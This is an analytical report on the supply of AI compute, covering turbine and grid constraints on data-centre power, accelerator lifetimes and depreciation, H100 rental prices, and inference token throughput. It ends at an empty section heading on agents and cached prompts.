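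GE Vernova expected to reach an annual rate of 20 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, and plans 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If it makes 27 in 2029, its output from mid-2026 to the end of 2030 will be:

10 + 20 + 24 + 27 + 30 = 111 gigawatts

That is just short of the 116 gigawatts under contract. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that only 53 of those gigawatts were firm orders. The other 63 were reservations, which hold a customer's place in the queue. GE Vernova could complete the firm orders by the end of 2028. Some reservations may never become orders, since Patel says people who foresaw the shortage bought turbine capacity early and now charge a premium for it. But GE Vernova turned 10 gigawatts of reservations into orders in one quarter, so many of these customers clearly intend to buy.

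Data centres compete with other customers for these turbines. GE Vernova's chief executive expected data centres to account for about a third of the company's US gas-power deals, according to Megaproject (2025). Siemens Energy says buyers with other uses for turbines have postponed their decisions, much as phone buyers have with memory.

Turbine manufacturers are responding to the shortage. Siemens Energy expects to deliver 15 to 16 gigawatts in 2026 and is adding capacity, while Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Sonal Patel, 2026) reports that the Italian company Ansaldo has re-entered the US market. But manufacturers are cautious. An analyst at BNP Paribas told Utility Dive that GE Vernova's expansion to 30 gigawatts depended on firming up future orders. In June, a Siemens Energy executive still called the market "supply-constrained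 rather than demand-constrained", according to S&P Global.

### Power without the grid

Patel thinks combined-cycle turbines are only one of many options. Developers can use jet engines adapted for power generation, ship engines, piston engines like those in trucks, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Most of these cost more or pollute more than a combined-cycle plant, but several are easier to get. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment and counts hundreds of gigawatts of orders for data centres. Patel expects each of these technologies to provide tens of gigawatts by 2030.

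On-site power plants supply a data centre "behind the meter", without going through the public grid. Patel credits Elon Musk, whose company built Colossus 2, as the first to use gas this way for AI. Patel expects about half of new capacity to be behind the meter by the end of the decade, despite the higher cost. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that many of the largest proposed campuses also plan to operate entirely off the grid.

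Patel also sees a lot of spare capacity in the existing grid. Utilities build enough plants to meet demand on the hottest summer days, so part of the capacity is idle for most of the year. Patel estimates that data centres could use 20% of the US grid's capacity of about one terawatt, or 200 gigawatts, if batteries or occasional-use plants covered the peaks.

A data centre could also switch off when demand on the grid peaks. If it did so for 100 hours a year, it would lose 1.1% of its running time, worth $110 million to $150 million in rent per gigawatt. Waiting even a few months for a firm connection would cost far more. Patel concedes that the regulatory side "is not easy". Spare capacity in one region also doesn't help a data centre in another if the power lines between them are full.

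### Regulators, neighbours and electricians

In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees electricity transmission between states, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting large users. FERC wants faster studies of new connections, clear rules for on-site generation, and new kinds of service for customers who can reduce their use at short notice. This flexible service would open up some of the idle capacity that Patel describes.

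FERC also told the operators to explain how they would ensure enough generation for new users, which suggests that it does not assume that future supply will be sufficient. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) points out that the orders do not change any rules. The operators' replies were due on 17 August, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms*, and any reforms will take longer. States still decide where companies may build power plants.

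On-site generation does not remove the problem of reliability either, because a data centre may still need the grid when its own generators fail. In December 2025 FERC rejected the on-site generation rules of PJM, the largest US grid operator, because they did not fully account for data centres with their own generators when planning how much capacity the region needs, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*. Texas requires large users to cut consumption in grid emergencies, according to Compute Law Blog's *Large load grid connection and study agreements for AI data centers*.

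Even well-funded companies run into disputes. *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements* (Howland, 2026) describes Microsoft's objections to the terms for data centres in Wisconsin. In Illinois, the developer PowerHouse Hillwood has accused a utility of using its monopoly to block a project. On-site gas plants also need air-pollution permits, and Musk had trouble with these in Memphis. Patel thinks developers can avoid much of this by building in Texas or other places with fewer restrictions.

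*The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) also cites local opposition and shortages of skilled labour and equipment as obstacles. Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of planned data centre capacity to come online as planned. This is a good reason to discount announcements, but it matters less for forecasts based on visible construction, such as SemiAnalysis's.

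Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint". OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people at its peak. With the same number of workers per gigawatt, building 20 gigawatts at once would take about 83,000 people, and 100 gigawatts about 417,000. The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians. Higher wages will attract more workers, and Patel expects factories in Asia to assemble whole rows of servers with their cooling and power equipment, leaving much less work to do on site.

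### Can US power keep up with the chips?

Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026. An estimate based on chip sales is similar. If the industry sells 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and each gigawatt powers 1.2 million of them, as at Colossus 2, the new chips need about 27 gigawatts worldwide. Patel says that more than 70% of AI data centres are in the United States, and 70% of that power would be about 19 gigawatts.

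The next table extends this calculation on the assumptions that chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, compute per gigawatt rises 40% a year and the US share stays at 70%. The last column includes Patel's allowances for losses and spare capacity.

| Year | New AI capacity worldwide (gigawatts) | New AI capacity in the US (gigawatts) | Power plants needed for it (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 27 | 19 | 32 |
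| 2027 | 48 | 34 | 56 |
| 2028 | 86 | 60 | 101 |
| 2029 | 154 | 108 | 180 |
| 2030 | 275 | 193 | 321 |

Patel's interviewer, citing a SemiAnalysis post, said the three big turbine makers could make 60 gigawatts of turbines a year. US data centres alone would need almost all of that in 2027. They will get much less, so most of their power has to come from the existing grid and other technologies.

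Even if data centres could use all of the idle 200 gigawatts, that capacity would run out in 2029. New US sites added from 2026 to 2028 would draw about 140 gigawatts, including losses, and those added in 2029 would draw another 135. From then on, the country would have to add the equivalent of almost a fifth of its present grid every year, and soon a third.

Power therefore looks manageable until about 2028, though with delays at many sites. Companies have already ordered much of the equipment, and Patel says that part of Google's 2026 spending goes on deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029. His optimism seems less justified for 2029 and 2030, because ordered generators may not arrive on time and a few good sites in Texas are weak evidence that companies can find places for 100 gigawatts a year. Companies can build more abroad, and OpenAI's first 200 megawatts in the United Arab Emirates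 began operating around the start of December. But according to Uptime Institute, North America accounted for 80% of the power in data centre proposals made in 2025.

Patel mainly argues that the supply chains for power are much simpler than those for chips. That seems right, since many companies can make an engine, while only ASML makes EUV tools. Power could still become the scarcer input for a year or two if fabs expand on schedule but grid reforms are delayed.

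### Power for the largest training runs

A single training run can need more power than any one place can supply. Epoch AI and EPRI project that the largest runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, up from just over 100 megawatts when they made the forecast. The lower figure extends the past growth of 2.2-fold a year. For the upper one, they divided the growth in training compute, 4- to 5-fold a year, by the growth in chip efficiency and in the length of runs. With middle values for compute and length:

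4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15) = 2.8-fold a year

Power grows faster in this case because developers can't keep making training runs longer. Many already last more than 100 days, and a model that takes a year to train may be out of date by the time it is finished.

The forecast estimates how much power developers would want if the trends continued. Epoch AI and EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply that power, and they doubt that the upper end is feasible. An earlier Epoch AI study of limits to 2030 found that more than 5 gigawatts was possible.

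GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations would have taken roughly 115 megawatts with 8-bit arithmetic, or 230 with 16-bit, if its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days and were as efficient as those in Colossus 2. The higher figure is close to the past trend and the lower one is well below it, so neither supports growth of 2.8-fold a year so far.

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for compute at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the revised figure for Colossus 2 fits this trend. Construction now under way points to slower growth in power at the largest sites. Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest site in Epoch AI's early November ranking of planned capacity, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That is growth of about 1.5-fold a year from Colossus 2. If this rate continued, the largest site would reach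 roughly 6 gigawatts by the end of 2030, so a 16-gigawatt training run would need several sites working together. Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus, but this requires fast links between them.

Epoch AI and EPRI also thought total AI capacity could plausibly exceed 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, with more than 50 in the United States. That estimate now looks low. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of compute to power, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 need about 22 gigawatts, and the 2026 chips add another 27. Even if companies then added only 25 gigawatts a year, worldwide capacity would pass 100 gigawatts around the end of 2028.

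## How long accelerators last and why old ones rent for more

An accelerator adds to the world's compute only while somebody keeps it running. Its physical life ends when it fails, and its economic life ends when it earns less than it costs to run. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner's accounts spread the purchase price. These lifetimes can differ by several years, and much of the disagreement about old chips comes from using evidence about one to answer a question about another.

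### How often accelerators fail

The best-known public record of failures comes from Meta, which logged every interruption while training its Llama 3 model and published the results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days, 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faults in the GPUs' HBM another 72. As an annual rate, that is:

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 = 9.1%

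If 9.1% of chips died every year and nobody repaired them, 62% would still work after five years and 56% after six. The true losses are probably smaller, because Meta counted interruptions, and some of the chips will have gone back to work after a reset or a repair. New hardware also tends to fail more often in its first months. Without the memory faults, the annual rate is 6.1%.

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui et al., 2025) provides somewhat newer data on 1,056 A100s and H100s in a University of Illinois supercomputer, collected over two and a half years. Memory errors were about three times as frequent on an H100 as on an A100, Nvidia's previous generation, but the H100's other critical hardware was more reliable. The study counted errors rather than dead chips, so the data don't show how long either chip lasts. The results suggest that newer chips aren't uniformly more or less reliable than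 older ones.

On either set of figures, most accelerators will outlast the five or six years that their owners usually plan for.

### When an old chip stops paying for itself

Patel puts the cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour, spread over five years. Most of that is the price of the chip, the server and the network, which the owner has already paid and can't recover by switching the chip off. Electricity costs only about $0.10 an hour. Staff, spare parts and data centre space add to the running cost, but it remains far below $1.40.

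An owner who rents out an H100 for $1 an hour is therefore losing money on the original purchase but should still keep it running. This is why a chip can have a long economic life even when buying it was a mistake.

The calculation also treats the chip's place in the data centre as cheap. If power is so scarce that a newer chip can't be installed until the old one is removed, running the old one costs the operator whatever the newer one would have earned.

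### The depreciation dispute

Companies depreciate servers, spreading the purchase price as an expense over each server's expected life, usually in equal amounts. At the end of 2025, Alphabet, Oracle and CoreWeave used six years, Microsoft up to six, and Meta five and a half. Amazon had shortened the expected life of some servers from six years to five at the start of that year because AI technology was developing so quickly.

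In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, said these periods were too long. Nvidia releases new chips every year or two, and Burry thought the old ones lost their value after two or three years. He estimated that the large companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and so overstate their profits.

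The depreciation period a company chooses has a large effect on its reported profits while spending is growing. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on servers this year, after raising its spending by 50% every year. It reports depreciation of $46 billion this year with a six-year schedule, or $70 billion with a three-year schedule. Total depreciation on each server is the same either way, so a schedule that overstates profits now will understate them later.

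Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because the chips stay useful that long. It added that A100s, released in 2020, were still running at high utilisation and making money for their owners. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without being profitable. He is right, because an owner keeps a chip running as long as the income from it covers electricity and upkeep. High utilisation is therefore weak evidence for a six-year schedule. Nvidia also has an interest in customers believing that its chips last.

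Rents are better evidence. A company that put an H100 into service in mid-2023 and rented it out on one-year contracts could have got about $2.98 an hour in the first year, $2.30 in the second and $1.85 in the third, at the midpoints of the price ranges SemiAnalysis has collected. Those three rates add up to $7.13, while Patel's $1.40 an hour for buying and running the chip adds up to $7.00 over five years. If the chip was never idle, the company had therefore recovered the purchase price and five years of running costs after three years, and everything the chip has earned since then is profit.

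So Burry seems to have been wrong about H100s bought in 2023. The first buyers may have paid more than Patel's figure, but the rent they can still get is high enough to cover the difference. But nobody yet knows what chips bought in 2026 will earn in their fourth to sixth years. They cost more, partly because of memory prices, and those years will fall after 2028, when new chip and memory factories should be in full production.

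### What an H100 rents for

The rental price of an H100 varies with the length of the contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* divides the rental market into three parts. Short-term rentals last less than three months and include on-demand use, which the customer can start and stop at will. Mid-term contracts run from three months to about three years. Long-term contracts run for four or five years, and AI laboratories sign most of them, often for 50 or 100 megawatts at a time.

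Providers usually leave on-demand prices unchanged for months, so when demand rises, their chips sell out before the price jumps. Prices for one-year contracts respond sooner because both smaller customers and laboratories that need extra capacity negotiate them. SemiAnalysis builds its index of one-year contract prices from a monthly survey of more than 100 providers and customers.

The table shows the price ranges in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, in dollars per H100 per hour. The one-year prices are based on the customer paying a quarter in advance.

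| Period | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint of the one-year range rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected it to fall, because Nvidia was delivering large numbers of its much faster Blackwell chips. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and some renewed into 2028. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s (an H100 with more memory), half of the providers it asked had none left.

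SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in reports of scarcity, because it sells the full version of this data to investors and arranges rentals between laboratories and neoclouds. Some of those rentals feed into the index. Its figures still deserve some trust, because they also show two and a half years of falling prices.

H100 rents don't support the popular claim that old chips have become more valuable than when they were new. In March 2026, the one-year rent had risen from its low point but was still about 23% below its level in the first half of 2023. Patel said that month that an H100 was worth more than three years earlier, which may be true of the work it can do.

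The company's composite index, which combines posted prices with the contract survey and gives extra weight to the largest clouds, did not reflect the shortage. It was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026.

Rents kept rising after the spring. The trading platform Ornn recorded an H100 price of $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% from $2.69 a month earlier, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The price ranged from about $2.50 to more than $3 during those 30 days, so a single day's figure means little. In mid-October an index of actual neocloud deals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price, based on only 36 listings, was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That gap of almost 30% is larger than most of the monthly changes reported in the news.

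There is less evidence on the A100. Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that on-demand prices at neoclouds had risen 15% to 20% since January for the A100, a six-year-old design, as well as for the H100 and the new B200 (a Blackwell chip).

### Rents since the share sell-off

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in October and November 2026, but H100 rents did not. On 22 November Sing Tao Daily reported that Nvidia's share price had fallen by almost half from its October high, while the H100's rent had risen nearly 60% in a year. A 60% rise from SemiAnalysis's one-year price in November 2025 gives about $2.75, almost exactly the price in October's neocloud deals. H100 and H200 rents rose again in the week to 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*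 (2026).

The Sing Tao report mentions that tighter credit, rather than higher demand, could explain the higher rents. A neocloud that can't borrow can't buy new chips, and a customer that can't borrow has to rent instead of buying. Both would raise the rent of chips already installed, even if demand for AI hadn't grown.

Rents for the newest chips show the first signs of weakness. EconoTimes put the B300, the most expensive of the common Blackwell chips, at $10.85 an hour, 5.7% less than a week earlier, while the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52. In late November SpaceX cut its rental price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, and Anthropic handed some chips back, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a surplus that had built up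 within weeks. The same publication's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out capacity they no longer needed.

These reports are worth taking seriously, but they cover only a few weeks at the top of the market. SpaceX's new price nearly matches the B300's market price, so the company may only have stopped charging far more than its competitors. Politics may also explain part of the surplus, since Parekh notes that new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia could free capacity for American customers. If the surplus is real and lasts, H100 rents should start to fall within a few months, because customers who settled for old chips will switch to new ones.

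### Two theories of what sets the rent

Patel offers two ways to think about the price of an old chip, one of which is based on the cost of replacing it. If customers could buy as many new chips as they wanted, nobody would pay more for an H100 than for the same amount of work on a newer chip, and each generation does that work more cheaply.

Take an H100 that rents for $2 an hour in 2024. By 2026, a Blackwell chip does three times the work for 1.5 times the rent:

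$2 × 1.5 / 3 = $1 per H100's worth of work

Rubin chips become plentiful in 2027. They do three times as much again for twice the rent:

$1 × 2 / 3 = $0.67

Patel rounds this to $0.70. On this theory, the H100 loses two thirds of its rent in three years, and Burry's fears look reasonable.

In the other theory, a chip's rent depends on the value of what it produces. If new chips are scarce, customers can't switch to them, so they will pay up to what they can earn with an old one. That amount rises when models improve. Patel's example is GPT-5.4, which is better than GPT-4 and uses fewer of its weights for each token, so the same H100 produces more tokens and each is worth more. Patel guesses that customers might eventually have spent tens of billions of dollars on GPT-4's output, compared with more than a hundred billion on GPT-5.4's. Competition keeps the laboratories from charging the full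 value, so a chip's rent rises less than the value of its output.

The theories are largely compatible, because replacement cost sets the rent when supply can expand and the value of the output sets it when supply can't. Supply can nearly always expand given enough time, so replacement cost should set the rent in the long run.

#### Relative prices don't settle it

The rent gap between old and new chips can't be used to decide between the theories. The investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote in April 2026 that the B200's rent had more than doubled in six weeks, from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour, and that the gap between its rent and the H200's had widened to $1.80. He took the wider gap as a sign that older chips were losing value.

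Subtracting the gap leaves $3.15 for the H200, more than the B200 had cost six weeks before. The H200 had gained value, but more slowly than the B200. By September, Ornn put the price of the H200 at $4.56 and the B200 at $6.75. The gap had widened again, to $2.19, even though the H200's price had risen 45% since April and the B200's only 36%.

Under both theories, a chip's rent should be roughly proportional to the work it does, so an old chip should rent for less than a new one. A B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, and in September it rented for 2.1 times as much. That is close to proportional, as we would expect whether chips were scarce or plentiful.

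The B200 costs less than one might expect, given how much faster Blackwell is for some kinds of inference. SemiAnalysis explains that H100s can still be the best value for training, so customers can keep training on old chips and move other work to new ones.

#### Comparing rent with the cost of new capacity

Comparing rents with the cost of building more capacity distinguishes the theories. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects the prices customers pay per megawatt under contracts of different lengths. Colossus 2 holds about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which provide 10.5 million H100-equivalent hours a year. Dividing the annual price per megawatt by this number gives a rough hourly rent, since sites and chips differ.

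| Contract | Revenue per megawatt a year (millions) | Rent per H100-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | about $40 | $3.80 |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period (HSBC's estimate for SpaceX) | $22–50 | $2.10–4.80 |
| Three years (IREN) | over $20 | over $1.90 |
| Five years (IREN, for Nvidia) | $18.2–18.7 | $1.70–1.80 |
| Five years (Nscale, average) | $13.5 | $1.30 |
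| Five years (IREN, for Microsoft) | $9.7 | $0.90 |
| Cost of building, spread over five years | $8.6–11.4 | $0.80–1.10 |

New capacity costs about $1 per H100-equivalent hour to build, which is what Patel's replacement theory predicts for an H100 in 2026. With running costs and a normal profit, the rent might be $1.50. The neocloud deals in October were at $2.74, and new capacity on short contracts rents for $3.80. So chips are scarce, and scarcity accounts for about half of what customers pay for an H100. Expensive memory raises the cost of new servers and has led some operators to postpone purchases, but it can't explain a gap this large, because the building costs in the table are from 2026 and already include it.

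The long contracts suggest that the market doesn't expect this to last. Customers pay $40 million a year for a megawatt they can give up within months, but only about $18.5 million when they commit to five years. If both prices are fair, the parties expect an average of $18.5 million over the five years. Rents that start at $40 million and fall 40% a year have that average:

(40 + 24 + 14.4 + 8.6 + 5.2) / 5 = $18.4 million

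That decline is faster than in Patel's example of unlimited chips, where the rent halves in two years (29% a year), so part of the discount must have other causes. A five-year contract lets a neocloud borrow cheaply, so it will accept a lower price. But the whole discount is hard to explain without some expectation that compute will become cheaper.

In April, by contrast, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Silicon Data found that long contracts weren't always cheaper than on-demand prices, because some companies paid extra to be sure of having chips later. The two findings come from different kinds of deal, so expectations may have changed less than they seem to have.

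#### Falling token prices

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price of renting a GPU rose during 2026 while the price of tokens plunged. Phillips concludes that the AI industry's costs are rising above what it can charge. The divergence is also another objection to the value theory, because if an H100's rent depended on the value of its tokens, one might expect the two prices to move together.

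But a company that rents a chip by the hour cares about income per hour:

income per hour = tokens per hour × price per token

If the price per token halves but better software and smaller models triple the number of tokens an accelerator produces per hour, its hourly income rises by 50%. Rents can therefore rise while token prices fall, without anybody losing money. Phillips compares an hourly price with a price per token but leaves out the number of tokens per hour, so the comparison can't show that providers are "underwater".

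Phillips's argument about spending is stronger. Ara Kharazian of Ramp, a business payments company, said the heaviest users of AI were slowing their spending the most because cheap models had become good enough for much of their work. If customers' total spending stopped growing while the number of chips more than doubled every year, the average income per chip would fall, and high rents could not last.

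### What old chips reveal about the bottleneck

Companies that can't get enough new chips keep every working H100 because it is still useful. But if they have new chips and not enough power to run them, they have a reason to remove the H100s, which use power the new chips need.

The amounts involved are easy to estimate. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 had about 600 H100-equivalents per megawatt, half as many as Colossus 2. At $2.74 an hour, a megawatt of H100s earns

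600 × 8,760 × $2.74 = $14.4 million a year

and a megawatt of Blackwell chips, with 1,200 H100-equivalents, earns $28.8 million at the same rate. An owner who removes the H100s to make room for Blackwells gains the difference, $14.4 million. An owner who finds another megawatt gains the full $28.8 million and keeps the H100s too. Replacement is therefore a second choice, for owners who can't get more power soon. If the new site is a year late, leaving the Blackwells in a warehouse costs $28.8 million per megawatt, and giving up the H100s costs half as much.

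The case for replacing old chips grows stronger as new ones improve. Meta's planned Hyperion campus should provide the computing power of about 2,500 H100s per megawatt. H100s would earn only 24% as much as chips like those from the same power, so an owner short of power would readily replace them.

High rents alone don't show whether chips or power are scarce, because a shortage of either raises the rent of every running chip. Decisions about old chips are more informative. In the spring of 2026, customers were renewing H100 contracts for years ahead, and laboratories were keeping their H100 and H200 clusters even as their Blackwell sites opened. This fits a shortage of chips much better than a shortage of power. A chip shortage is also consistent with the evidence on N3 wafers and memory, and with Patel's view that American companies can find enough power for now.

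Three things would suggest that power had become the tighter limit: owners scrapping or selling H100s that still work, second-hand chips becoming cheap while rents stay high, and customers refusing to renew where power is short. Growth in the surplus of unsold servers reported by The Information would instead suggest that some buyers have reached the limit of what they can or will pay.

### How much compute old chips add

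If old accelerators last longer than expected, the world has more compute than a forecast based on a short chip life would suggest. The difference is small as long as sales are growing fast.

When annual sales grow by a factor of g every year, the total ever sold grows by the same factor. The total L years ago was therefore smaller by a factor of gᴸ, and the share of all compute ever sold that is more than L years old is

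g^(−L)

At 2.5-fold annual growth, chips more than three years old make up 1/2.5³ = 6.4% of total computing power, and those more than five years old make up 1/2.5⁵ = 1.0%. For chips more than two years old, the formula gives 16%, close to the share based on actual sales through 2024. The 6.7 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year would make up about 13% of the total at the end of 2026, if sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026.

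The share depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Annual growth in sales | More than three years old | More than five years old |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6% | 1% |
| 1.5-fold | 30% | 13% |
| 1.2-fold | 58% | 40% |

The middle column shows how much the compute in use would rise if every chip ran for the companies' six years instead of Burry's three. The increase is 6% at today's growth rate, which is less than a month of growth, and 30% if growth is 1.5-fold a year. If sales stayed flat for several years, the compute in use would equal annual sales multiplied by the life of a chip, so doubling the life would double the compute.

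Long-lived chips can therefore help make up for a shortage of new ones. Forecasters need to count them carefully only if they expect chip production to stall.

Old chips account for a much larger share of power use than of compute. If efficiency improves 40% a year, growing compute 2.5-fold a year requires power to grow 2.5 / 1.4 = 1.79-fold a year. Chips more than three years old then use 1/1.79³ = 17.5% of the power but provide only 6% of the compute. The newest chips would be about 1.6 times as efficient as the average chip in use. Replacing the old chips with new ones that use the same power would provide 28% of present compute instead of 6%, a net gain of about 21%.

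That would take nearly half a year's production of new chips. While chips are scarce, owners can install new ones at new sites and keep the old ones running. If chip production catches up with demand and power runs short around 2029, removing old chips early to free power for new ones could add more compute than keeping them did.

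## How much AI output a fixed supply of chips can produce

Customers pay for output such as answers and finished code. The amount one chip can produce rises when engineers improve the software that runs a model, when smaller models become able to do the same job, and when new chips have more memory or faster links. A count of chips, or of their operations per second, misses most of these gains.

Better software can improve the performance of existing chips within weeks. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) measured how well different chips run coding agents. Until 21 August, AMD's MI355X roughly matched Nvidia's B200 on performance per dollar for one Chinese model. Then engineers improved vLLM, a free program for running language models, and the B200 moved ahead.

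### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce. It assumed that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 were running Kimi K2.6, then the strongest model with downloadable weights. The model runs across a full rack of 72 linked chips. In the simplest example, each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000 tokens.

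A GB200 rack performs 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at 4-bit precision and reads 576 terabytes a second from its HBM. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes, but uses only 32 billion of them for each token.

The rack first reads the prompt, a stage called prefill. It can process all 8,000 tokens at once, so it loads the weights only once, which takes 0.9 milliseconds however many users it is serving. The arithmetic takes longer:

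8,000 tokens × 32 billion weights × 2 operations / (7.2 × 10¹⁷) = 0.7 milliseconds per user

Attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, raises the arithmetic time to about 1 millisecond per user. With 100 users the arithmetic takes 100 milliseconds, so arithmetic speed limits prefill.

The rack then writes the answer, a stage called decoding. Each token depends on the one before, so the rack has to load the weights 1,000 times:

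1,000 × 500 gigabytes / 576 terabytes a second = 868 milliseconds

This time is the same for one user or a thousand. Reading each user's KV cache adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user, and the arithmetic takes about as long. Memory bandwidth therefore limits decoding.

A chip can calculate while it loads the next data, so Epoch AI takes the time for each stage to be the larger of the calculation time and the memory time. Operators can also overlap the two stages, by starting on new prompts while the rack writes earlier answers. The rule then applies to the totals. For B users:

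calculation: 1.0B + 0.5B = 1.5B milliseconds

memory: 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

### Why more users help only up to a point

The two times are equal at 869 users. Adding users up to that number raises total output, because the weights are loaded once for all of them. Beyond that number the arithmetic units are always busy, so extra users only make everyone wait longer.

| Users per rack | Calculation (seconds) | Memory (seconds) | Output of the rack (tokens per second) | Speed for each user (tokens per second) |
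|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 374,000 | 935 |
| 870 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 | 1.87 | 667,000 | 330 |
| 4,000 | 6.00 | 2.87 | 667,000 | 170 |

The crossover is approximate because Epoch AI gives the arithmetic time for decoding as 0.3 milliseconds per user in one place and 0.5 in the final sum. Using 0.3 would put the crossover at nearly 1,100 users. The crossover also depends on prompt length, and falls to 130 users at 25,000 tokens because attention requires so much arithmetic.

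Speculative decoding, another common technique, also lowers the crossover. A small model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them in one pass. Each correct prediction saves the large model a pass through its weights. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed and raises total output 1.6- to 2-fold, but only while memory is the limit.

Real systems show the same trade-off between total output and speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports a test of Nvidia's new Rubin rack by MLCommons, an industry body. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second but only 32 per user, and one user in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first word. SemiAnalysis found that raising a GB300 rack's speed per user by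 80%, from 152 to 274 tokens a second, cut output per chip by 77%. A provider that promises fast answers therefore needs several times as many chips to produce the same total output as one that sells slow answers.

### From theory to measured speeds

The formula leaves out inefficient software and delays between chips. To correct for these, Epoch AI compared it with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design as K2.6. The formula fit those runs best when it assumed that chips reached 65% of their rated calculation speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with an extra delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections reduced the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

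At that rate, the 27,000 GB200 racks would produce about 11 billion tokens a second, and the 21,000 GB300 racks would bring the total to 20 billion. Longer prompts sharply reduce this output. The last column also counts the tokens that the chips read as input.

| Prompt and answer (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Tokens read and written per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
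| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Output falls 40-fold from the first row to the last, but total tokens processed fall less than threefold. Most of the drop in output comes from the extra input the chips must process for each answer. Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, so whether these chips were enough depended mainly on how long people's requests were.

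The correction for real-world delays may be too small. Without it, the formula overestimated measured speeds fivefold on average. The error was smaller for the fastest runs, but even those used far fewer chips than a full rack. If the uncorrected formula also overestimated the speed of full racks fivefold, the top figure would be about 6 billion tokens a second.

The choice of model matters nearly as much. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot charged for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price was profit and that Moonshot sold close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 would cost about 3.75 times as much to run as Kimi K2.6, and the same chips would produce only 130 million to 5 billion GPT-5.5 tokens a second.

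The estimate also counts every chip as installed and running inference, which overstates output because laboratories use many of the chips for training. But it leaves out chips other than the two Blackwell models, which made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and so understates the total. These errors partly cancel, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

### Agents and cached prompts

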